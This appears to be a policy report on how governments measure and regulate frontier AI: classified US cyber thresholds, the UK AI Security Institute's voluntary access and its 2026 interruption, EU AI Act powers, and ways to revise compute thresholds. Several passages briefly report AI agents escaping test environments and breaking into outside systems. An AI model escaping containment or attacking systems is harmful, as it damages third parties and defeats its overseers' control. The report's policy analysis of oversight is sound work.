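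Testers can have that access without taking orders from the people who use their results. They could brief the White House directly while a director with a fixed term decided how to interpret the tests and when to publish the results. The present arrangement gives testers the access but no visible protection for their independence. There is also no sign yet of the extra money.

### An outside check on the NSA

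The NSA has a similar problem under the executive order. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads the order as letting the agency's director both set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it. If the benchmark is badly designed, no outside expert could find the mistake.

The proposed remedy has two parts. First, the Defense Department would appoint government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors. These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and do not depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when outside assessors check the security of cloud services. Second, NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation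 does.

The extra step would take time, and it would shorten the testing if it had to fit into the 30-day review. The Federation of American Scientists considers the cost manageable because the centres already work under government contracts. A larger weakness is that the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which sponsors several of these centres, so those centres would be independent of the companies but not of the department whose work they were checking. They could still find technical errors, such as a benchmark that gives a model too few attempts. Congress could guard against political pressure by having the assessors send their reports to its intelligence committees as well as to the department.

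The criteria for trusted partners would be easier to introduce. NIST could publish them without revealing anything about the benchmark, and companies would know how to qualify.

### What a public rule could rest on

If Congress made the 30-day review compulsory for any model above the NSA's classified threshold, the law could function, because the government could tell each developer privately whether its model was covered and a judge could examine the evidence in a closed hearing if the developer objected. But competitors could not check whether officials had treated two similar models alike, and voters would not know whether the threshold had moved because AI had improved or because a company had good connections.

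Publishing the number of covered models would help only a little. If the NSA designated three models in one half-year and six in the next, AI might have become better at hacking, or the agency might have lowered the threshold. Readers could interpret the numbers only if they knew when the threshold or benchmark had changed, and the agency could announce those dates without giving the new value.

It would be safer if Congress triggered the legal duty with a measure that outsiders can check, such as training compute, which Heim and Koessler suggest as a first filter. A developer would know in advance that it had to notify the government of a large training run, and an auditor could check its calculation. The results of classified tests would affect only what happened after the notification.

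NIST's planned AI Technology Evaluation could eventually provide a better trigger. NIST could publish the scores while keeping the test material from developers. If the evaluation included a hacking test, a law could impose a duty when a model reached a stated score. The NSA could then compare the public scores with its own classified results to check that the test still reflected the real danger. If the two differed widely, NIST would have reason to revise the public test.

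Some decisions will still have to rest on secret evidence, especially when a model has found a security flaw that nobody has fixed yet. A law could let officials delay the model's release for a short, fixed period and require them to explain the decision once the flaw was fixed. Secrecy would then be an exception that officials had to justify each time, whereas under the 2026 framework even the rules of the review are secret.

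## The United Kingdom and the European Union: access by goodwill and access by law

Britain, like the United States, relies on developers' consent to test their models before release, but it has put far more money into the testing. In the European Union, the law has allowed the European Commission since 2 August 2026 to demand access to general-purpose models and to fine a developer that refuses.

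### AISI's money, staff and agreements

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* justified the new body by arguing that governments could not make effective AI policy until they understood the technology better. ABC News's comparison with the American centre implies a budget of about $80 million a year for the institute. Bloomberg has called AISI the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

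Kanishka Narayan (2026), the British minister for AI, said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that AISI had more than a hundred technical experts. If each cost $250,000 a year, a hundred of them would use less than a third of the institute's budget. AISI can therefore also pay for computing, and it says it has committed more than £15 million to research grants.

In 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised technical jobs at salaries between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, while leading developers pay experienced researchers several times as much. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, nevertheless judge that AISI has brought top technical talent into government. AISI recruits more or less continuously. Four of eight openings on its jobs page were general invitations to express interest, including one for a research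 director.

Developers give the AI Security Institute (AISI) access under voluntary arrangements that grew out of their 2023 pledge. AISI has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, and the British government signed broader memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. These memoranda record each side's intentions, and neither side can enforce them in court. Companies still have reasons to cooperate, because they get free testing from people who can draw on classified knowledge, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI's pre-release tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities.

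AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model if the company stops cooperating, and only new legislation could provide one. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records that in July 2025 the minister Feryal Clark, asked about statutory powers for AISI, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. It also records that the House of Lords received a similar answer in October to a question about binding regulatory functions. This approach makes sense for a tool that reads medical scans, which a medicines regulator can judge, but no existing British regulator is responsible for finding out whether an unreleased general-purpose model can hack into a power station.

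### How AISI lost access and got it back

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 was for general use and had extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 had looser safeguards and was for vetted users only. METR had tested the model before its release, but AISI had not. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out.

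*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that the company was working with the US government to widen access. It also quotes the Cabinet Office's reply that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic and other companies. In the same week, AISI tested Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model.

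On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reported that the administration's stated aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models.

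The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its position. According to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), the reversal followed private lobbying by Narayan and restored AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Politico had not named Google DeepMind among the affected companies. Reuters summarised the same report in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), writing that American developers could now give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration.

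Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. It was longer for Mythos 5.1, which AISI had been without for 40 days by 11 October, counting only from the model's release.

### Whose decision it was

News reports disagreed about who had shut AISI out. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) gives two accounts. Its subheading says Anthropic "declined to submit" a model for the second time in a month, while the body attributes the decision to a White House request.

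| Account | Date | Who held the models back |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Times, as reported by Kelly | 9 September | Anthropic declined to submit Mythos 5.1 |
| Politico, as reported by Stan | 24 September | The White House asked, and Anthropic appeared to have agreed |
| IT Pro, under its headline | 25 September | Anthropic declined a second time |
| Telegraph, as reported by Butcher | 11 October | The White House ordered companies to stop sharing |
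| Telegraph, as reported by Reuters | 11 October | The administration requested that companies not share |

There is good evidence that the White House was involved, since one of its officials defended the policy and a British official confirmed it. It is less clear that the policy explains Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1, which came more than three weeks before Politico's report. Butcher links the two. Anthropic's statement is consistent with that but does not mention any government requirement. The test of Astra in early September is hard to reconcile with a policy covering every new frontier model, unless American testers had already finished testing Astra.

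It probably made little difference to Anthropic whether the White House asked or ordered, because the government had already restricted who could use the company's models. In June, Bloomberg reported in *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026), the Commerce Department had made Anthropic obtain US approval before any foreign national used Fable 5 or Mythos 5. By July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026).

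The distinction matters more for Britain. If Anthropic had preferred not to take part, Parliament could fix the problem by making access compulsory. But such a law could not cancel an American export restriction, so the company would have to either break one country's law or keep the model out of Britain.

AISI probably lost few measurements this time. It could use Fable 5.1 like any other customer, although the safeguards would have blocked many of the requests it most wanted to make. It had also paused its own highest-risk cyber tests until 1 October, after its agents attacked outsiders. By 1 December it was publishing results from tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer could not have arranged.

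### What the European Commission can demand

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission, acting through the EU AI Office, can begin by requiring a developer to hand over the technical records that the Act obliges it to keep, and any further information officials need to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline.

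If the documents do not settle the matter, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk from the most capable models serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. Officials can request access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to test the model.

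If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also make the developer restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model. When this power over market access took effect in August, TNW described it as one of the main changes.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The same maximum applies whether a company breaches its duties, gives misleading information or refuses access to a model, so it would gain little by hiding a breach. A company could challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

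These powers suit investigations better than regular measurement, which would have to include models not suspected of any problem. The AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance only when documents have proved insufficient, and must give reasons whenever it requests access. Its power to investigate systemic risks is broader, and the Commission might use it to test the most capable models routinely, but a developer could object that a routine test is not an investigation. The AI Office can avoid this objection for models on public sale by testing them as a customer.

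### The staff behind the powers

In 2025 the Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff. AISI has a similar number of technical experts, but the AI Office's total includes lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrators. The office also has many other jobs, from promoting European AI research to helping apply the rest of the Act. Only some of its staff work on the safety of general-purpose models, and even fewer could run a difficult cyber test.

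The AI Office can buy some of the expertise it lacks. In 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million in total to help it assess risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Contractors could run tests, but officials would still have to judge whether the tests were good enough to support a decision that a company might challenge in court.

The Act also gives the AI Office a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, who may not have ties to AI developers. The panel can send the office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model the Commission has not yet treated as a systemic-risk model meets the conditions for that category. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then use its powers to request information or evaluate the model, but it does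 not have to.

This arrangement could help a small office notice models it would otherwise miss. For instance, a panel member might find that a little-known open-weight model did unusually well on a hacking benchmark. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a developer when it needs that information for its work. But an alert depends on someone outside the company seeing a sign of danger, so alerts are least useful for models that only the developer's employees can use.

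### The planned investigations and the research exemption

The first large test of these powers may come soon. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other systems. In October TNW, citing Euronews, had reported that the Commission was asking both companies how they contain and test their models.

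Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover such testing. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development activity on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. These lawyers argue that if the agents were running an unreleased model, their activity was testing before release, and the Commission has no authority over it, however much damage the agents did.

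The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Neither developer intended its agents to leave the test. A court could reasonably decide that an accidental break-in to another company's computers was not such testing, even though the agent was acting in the real world.

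The Commission's better argument rests on the duties for models with systemic risk. Their developers must assess and reduce risks that may arise from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use, and this duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission treats a model's life as beginning with its large pretraining run. An explanatory passage in the Act also says that models used only inside a company can be exempt from the ordinary duties, but that those with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant ones. Such passages help judges interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so courts may still accept the lawyers' reading.

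The outcome could also depend on which model was running. The exemption ends when a model goes on sale, so it would not protect a test that used a released model. Once a model is on the market, the Commission can ask how its developer tested it beforehand. The Commission could therefore investigate the safety records of the companies' current products and learn a good deal about the incidents, even if the incidents themselves were exempt.

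If the lawyers are right, European officials would have no right to test a model before it went on the market, or to test it at all if the company kept it for its own use. They might still know that the model existed or was coming, because a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. But they would not learn from that notice what the model could do.

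The Act is also limited to models that developers place on the EU market, and Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. The Commission might have argued that Europeans could buy the same underlying model under the name Fable 5.1, and asked to examine it with its safeguards reduced. Anthropic's description of the two as configurations of one model would have supported that argument. But a developer that sold no version in Europe would have no duty to give the Commission access, and the Commission would have no more power to demand it than AISI has.

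### What the network of institutes shares

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that have set up bodies like AISI, often with British help. Britain, the United States, the EU and several other governments work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. AISI reported that the network met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on international best practice.

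The network mainly shares methods. Members compare how they design tests, and they have run joint exercises to see why the same model gets different scores in different laboratories. The first exercise, in 2024, used Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone could download. Several institutes also use Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations. If two countries use the same software, tasks and token limits, they can more easily combine their results into one trend and find each other's mistakes.

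Countries could share the testing of released models, which could replace much of the work each would otherwise do alone. Canada could test one group of models and Japan another, and each could repeat a sample of the other's tests. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 shows that two institutes can share this work when a model is open-weight, because neither needs the developer's permission.

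The network could not replace early access to closed models. It has no access of its own, and most of the major developers are American. If the White House did not want British officials to have a model, it would probably not want the American centre to give them a detailed account of its capabilities. Even an institute willing to help may have promised the developer confidentiality. During the September interruption, the other members had no obvious way to get AISI what the United States was withholding.

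### Goodwill and law compared

Britain's approach produced measurements much sooner. In 2024, AISI was already testing models before their release, about two years before the Commission could demand access to any model. Its staff learned by working on real systems, and other governments now copy its methods. If Britain had waited for a law, it would probably have had neither the early results nor the staff to use a legal power well.

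Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI should now depend less on privileged access. They propose, among other measures, that it help set standards for private British companies that test AI. An official accreditation body could then certify those companies. This would create more qualified testers and keep AISI useful if developers shut it out again. It would not reveal what an unreleased model can do, because private testers would also need the developer's consent. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, predicts that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated.

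How much a government loses without early access depends on what it is trying to do. If it only wants to know how quickly publicly available models are improving, it can test each one on the day of release, and its measurements will be a few weeks behind. It loses more if it wants to warn hospitals about a new kind of attack, or to get a developer to fix weak safeguards before millions of people can use the model. It also loses access to versions with reduced safeguards.

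Legal access continues even if a company or a foreign government changes its mind, at least for models on sale in the EU. A developer that withholds such a model from the AI Office risks a fine and exclusion from a large market. But the Office has to justify its requests, may face years of litigation over the research exemption, and has less experience of testing than AISI.

Narayan drew on a British precedent in the October speech. Parliament's laws to protect children in factories achieved little until 1833, when the government created an inspectorate to enforce them, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Those inspectors also had a legal right to enter the mills. AISI has no such right, although it has many more experts. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" without saying whether that included access for AISI.

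A British law could give AISI the right to test frontier models on sale in Britain, including versions of them with reduced safeguards, and leave testing before release voluntary. Companies might then offer only what the law required, which would be a loss because much of AISI's best work has depended on their help. Some might also delay releases in Britain, which is a smaller market than the EU. The right would therefore work best as a fallback when cooperation fails.

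A trend-tracking rule could also cover models that officials cannot test. For example, it could require officials to treat an untested frontier model as above the threshold, and apply the stricter safeguards, until a test shows otherwise. Developers would then have a reason to offer access, and officials would not have to rely on old results. The requirement would burden a company whose own government had forbidden it to share the model, but the public needs protection from a model whose abilities are unknown even when the company is not to blame.

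## Laws that require thresholds to be revised

Officials who can measure AI progress still need a legal way to change an outdated threshold. Some laws let an agency change it, while others leave it to the legislature. The table compares three laws, a presidential order that is no longer in force, and the main AI safety bill in the US Congress.

| Law | Compute threshold | Who can change it | Does a change need new legislation? |
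|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | The European Commission | No |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | The legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Probably only the legislature | Probably |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023 to January 2025) | 10^26 | The Secretary of Commerce | No |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | 10^26 | An Under Secretary of Commerce, but only upwards | Only to lower it |

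Nobody has yet changed any of these figures.

### The European Union

The European Commission can change the EU's threshold by delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers that a law gives it. The Commission's *Article 51* requires it to do this "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art. It should consider evidence such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators, so it could bring test results into the definition without a new law.

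Under Article 97 of the Act, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, can veto a delegated act. They have three months to object and can extend that to six. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts.

Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reads Article 51 as a statutory duty to update the threshold. But the duty has no deadline, and the Commission judges when a change is necessary. A member state could ask the EU's Court of Justice to rule that the Commission had failed to act. To win, the state would probably have to show that the need for a change was beyond reasonable dispute.

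The Commission has been considering a change for more than a year. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans in September 2025. In February 2026, an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that in April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one and tens of models were about to cross the threshold.

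Officials can work around an outdated figure in individual cases, but each decision takes staff time. *Article 52* of the Act lets the European Commission designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, using criteria in an annex, such as benchmark results and number of users. The Commission can also update those criteria by delegated act, though the February note gave this low priority. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception that poses no systemic risk.

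### California and New York

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) lists evidence the department must consider, including technological advances, thresholds in federal and international law, and the views of interested groups. The department's recommendations have no legal effect until the legislature adopts them.

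In 2024 the California Assembly described amendments to SB 1047 that would have let a state body update the definition of a covered model from 2027. Governor Newsom later vetoed the bill. SB 53 kept regular review but left changes to the definition to legislators.

*California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, links the yearly review to the risk that more developers will cross the threshold as computing improves and investment grows. After Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models, the department's first report will also have to consider the opposite problem.

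New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* says the act uses California's threshold and, like California's law, counts later training toward it as well as the original run.

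A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to implement the act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Such rules normally cannot replace a number set in the law, so a new compute threshold would probably need another vote by the legislature. If California changed its figure and New York did not, developers would have to work with two definitions of a frontier model.

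New York's legislature revised a threshold in the RAISE Act before the law took effect. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the March amendment stopped using compute to decide which developers count as large and instead uses annual revenue above $500 million, as California does. Legislators who reopen a law to update a definition can also change its other provisions, and the same amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

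### The executive order of 2023

President Biden's executive order required the Secretary of Commerce to define which models developers had to report, and to update the definition regularly. Until the Secretary issued a definition, the threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

The Commerce Department proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An executive order is quick to write and revise, but the next president can just as quickly cancel both the threshold and the duty to review it.

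### Whether to raise or lower a threshold

People who agree that a compute threshold is out of date may disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Bertuzzi reported in 2025 that France and Germany wanted the EU to raise its threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. Anthropic wants the American threshold lowered to 10^25.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall depends on what the government wants it to cover. To cover only the few models at the frontier, the government must raise the threshold as training runs grow. To keep covering every model with a certain level of ability, it must lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. Suppose a threshold starts at 10^25 operations, the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, and efficiency improves sixfold a year. After two years, the first goal would require a threshold of 1.6 × 10^26 and the second would require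 2.8 × 10^23, which is nearly 600 times lower.

The EU's phrase "state of the art" does not settle whether the Commission should raise or lower the threshold. The law's examples, algorithms and hardware, suggest the drafters were thinking about what a given amount of compute can achieve, which favours lowering it. But a model that was dangerous in 2024 may no longer be state of the art in 2028, which favours raising it. A revision clause should therefore state its aim, so that courts and the public can judge whether a new figure serves it.

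### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill states its aim. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. It was referred to two House committees that day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

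The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) starts from California's figure of 10^26 operations, including later training, and then sorts developers by size over the previous 36 months:

| Developer of a model above 10^26 | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main added duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a transparency report for each new frontier model |
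| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Let a licensed outside organisation assess its safety work continuously |

These spending tests resemble the one Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed, but a company has to cross the compute threshold before they apply.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint, could change the thresholds by regulation to cover only the models and developers that present catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary would have to consider algorithmic and hardware efficiency, training costs, and inflation; review the thresholds at least every two years; and publish the reasons for each decision. A change could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

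However, the Under Secretary could only raise the thresholds. Raising them can account for inflation and growing budgets, but accounting for more efficient training requires lowering them. The bill therefore requires the Under Secretary to study evidence without the power to act on it fully.

If the Under Secretary learned that a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could help terrorists build a weapon, only Congress could lower the threshold to cover it. The Commerce Secretary could not use the bill's emergency power against the model, because that power applies only to frontier models. The government might still be able to use a different power, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic in June, because the bill's ban on other federal restrictions of this kind also covers only frontier models.

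Letting the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it can be defended on democratic grounds. Unlike raising the threshold, which frees companies from duties that Congress imposed, lowering it imposes duties on companies that Congress chose to leave out. Legislators may reasonably want to make that decision themselves. They could do so and still let the Under Secretary lower the threshold as far as a limit written into the law, such as 10^25.

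The bill is more flexible about testing. Developers would assess their own models first, and private bodies called independent verification organisations would then check the work of very large developers. To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and explain how its benchmarks would keep pace with new models. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an organisation's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. Officials would review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks at least once a year. The tests could therefore become harder while the compute threshold stayed the same or rose.

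An earlier draft, from June, would have permanently established the federal testing centre in law, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. None of the FRONTIER Act's nine sections does this (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The government would rely mainly on private organisations to measure risk, and would need enough expertise of its own to judge whether their methods had become obsolete.

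### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's plan

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill also relies on private evaluators. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), they would register with the Commerce Department, and AI companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the draft would have 72 hours after finishing its assessment to tell the department.

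Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the evaluators would not need a licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. To block a model, it would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's view or the evaluator's.

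Only Congress could strengthen these rules, and the draft would override state laws such as SB 53, so neither federal officials nor state legislators could tighten the standards if AI improved faster than expected. The draft has some advantages over the FRONTIER Act. Hashim praises its provisions on company security, models that escape containment and the risks of automated AI research. Anthropic also has reason to want courts involved, since officials had given it 90 minutes to withdraw two models in June. But a court can check whether officials have abused a power even if Congress does not set every standard.

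Anthropic said it would revise the draft after safety advocates objected (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft did not include everything the company wanted. Some ideas on pacing AI development were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could become policy language, according to the statement in Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

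Those ideas came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Amodei called in September for third-party evaluators and an antitrust waiver that would let companies coordinate on safety. In November, he outlined stronger legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies, and it would let the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

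Outsiders would therefore do much of the measuring, and the government would have more power to act on the results than under the leaked draft. The waiting period could also stay useful for longer than a compute threshold. If "much stronger" is judged against the company's previous model, the baseline would change with each release, without anyone having to update a fixed number. But someone would have to define how large an improvement counts, and a company could avoid the wait by making many small improvements. A law could prevent this by requiring that improvements since the last wait be added together.

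### How far a revised rule lags behind

Suppose Californian officials collect data in the second half of 2026 and publish their recommendation on 1 January 2027. The legislature passes a bill that September, and it takes effect on 1 January 2028. By then, 18 months have passed since officials began collecting data. If the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) keeps rising by 14 points a year, the rise over that period is

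14 × 18/12 = 21 points.

That is about four times the five-point gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra in early November 2026, and almost as large as the 24-point gap between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2. A rule based on what officials knew about GPT-5 could apply for the first time to models like Fable 5.2.

The lag keeps growing after the new rule takes effect. If legislators replace the rule a year later, the evidence behind it will be 30 months old on its last day, and the frontier will have risen 35 points in that time. Each further year without an update adds another 14 points.

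Other measures also change a great deal in 18 months. At a sixfold annual gain in efficiency, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train at the start would take about 7 × 10^24 at the end. Time horizons that double every 3.6 months would become 32 times as long. Government testers put leading open-weight models roughly four to eight months behind the frontier. If that gap held, then at least ten months before the rule took effect, anyone could have downloaded a model as capable as those the officials first studied.

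An agency is not always faster than a legislature at revising thresholds. In the next table, every route except the formula includes six months for collecting data. The EU's three-month objection period, the FRONTIER Act's 180-day wait and California's legislative calendar are real, but the other periods are assumptions.

| Route | Collecting data | Deciding | Waiting to take effect | Total | Rise in best ECI score |
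|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic formula | 1 month | None | None | 1 month | 1 point |
| EU delegated act | 6 months | 3 months | 3 months | 12 months | 14 points |
| FRONTIER Act regulation | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 18 months | 21 points |
| California bill | 6 months | 9 months | 3 months | 18 months | 21 points |

Under these assumptions, the federal agency takes as long as California's legislature. It would take longer if it waited for its next review, which happens every two years. California's legislature can also make a bill take effect immediately with a two-thirds vote.

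The lag matters most for thresholds that measure danger only indirectly, such as training compute. A duty could instead apply to any model that can help a novice make a biological weapon. That ability is as dangerous in 2028 as in 2026, so officials may need to update the test for it, but they do not need to move the threshold.

Legislators can reduce the lag by writing a rule for the models they expect when it takes effect. A rule written for the ECI score that the 14-point trend implied for November 2026 would have been six points too low, while one that assumed no progress after GPT-5 would have been 24 points too low.

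### An automatic formula

None of these AI laws changes its threshold automatically, though some laws in other fields do. In 2000 Congress set a $50 million threshold above which companies must notify the government of certain mergers, and told officials to adjust it each year in line with the size of the economy. By 2025 the threshold was $126.4 million.

The democratic case for a formula is that legislators approve it openly and nobody can quietly change it later. Companies can predict their duties, and lobbyists have no yearly decision to influence. A formula also removes almost all of the delay in revising the threshold.

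A formula that adjusts the threshold every year also repeats any mistake every year. If a law divided its compute threshold by six each year but efficiency only tripled each year, the threshold would be eight times too low after three years. Officials who adjust merger thresholds can use official economic statistics, but estimates of AI efficiency are far less certain. A law could limit the damage by capping the yearly change and letting officials suspend the formula if they publish their reasons.

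A formula based on the ECI would also raise a legal problem. Epoch AI, an unelected private group without government supervision, could change companies' legal duties by adding a benchmark to the index. American courts have objected since the 1930s to laws that let private groups make binding rules. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring an agency to check and adopt the index's figure before it has legal effect.

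### Change by an agency

The EU's clause, Biden's order and the FRONTIER Act all give an agency the power to revise the threshold. Officials can study technical evidence that most legislators don't have time to read, and can act without waiting for a majority in the legislature. They usually have to explain their decision, and companies can challenge it in court.

The main democratic objection is that unelected officials decide whom the law covers. The EU's treaties limit this by allowing delegated acts to change only the "non-essential" parts of a law. In the United States, Congress has to give the agency a principle to follow. The FRONTIER Act's aim of covering models that present catastrophic risk would probably be enough, since American courts have accepted much vaguer principles.

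Agencies also face pressure from companies and politicians. The Commission has had to weigh the French and German request for a higher threshold against experts' advice, and has so far left the threshold unchanged. Legislators can give an agency the power to revise a threshold, but they cannot assume the agency will use it. A deadline would help, and on this point the FRONTIER Act's requirement to publish a decision every two years, even a decision to change nothing, is better than the EU's "when necessary". Two years is still a long time at the present pace of AI progress.

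### Advice to a legislature

California's approach leaves the choice to legislators, whom voters can remove. Legislators can also make larger changes than an agency that may only adjust a number. For example, they could replace the training compute threshold with a test of hacking ability, or regulate developers based on how much they spend.

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (ETO AGORA, 2024), a federal bill, took the same approach. It set a threshold of 10^26 and required the Secretary of Commerce to recommend changes to Congress at least every two years.

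Legislators can still ignore the advice. They may be busy, or divided over an unrelated part of the law, and the old threshold stays in force until they change it. Publishing the advice makes inaction harder to hide but does not prevent it.

One option is to let a recommended threshold change take effect unless the legislature rejects it. The EU's delegated acts work roughly this way. Rejecting a change would be harder for the US Congress, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that one chamber cannot cancel an agency's decision by itself. Both chambers would have to pass a measure and send it to the president, who could veto it.

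### Expiry unless renewed

A law can also make a provision lapse on a set date unless someone acts to keep it. The FRONTIER Act does this for emergency orders. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a dangerous model provisionally for 45 days or, after making a full written finding, for 90 days, and could renew the 90-day order only with a new finding. The June draft would override state AI laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

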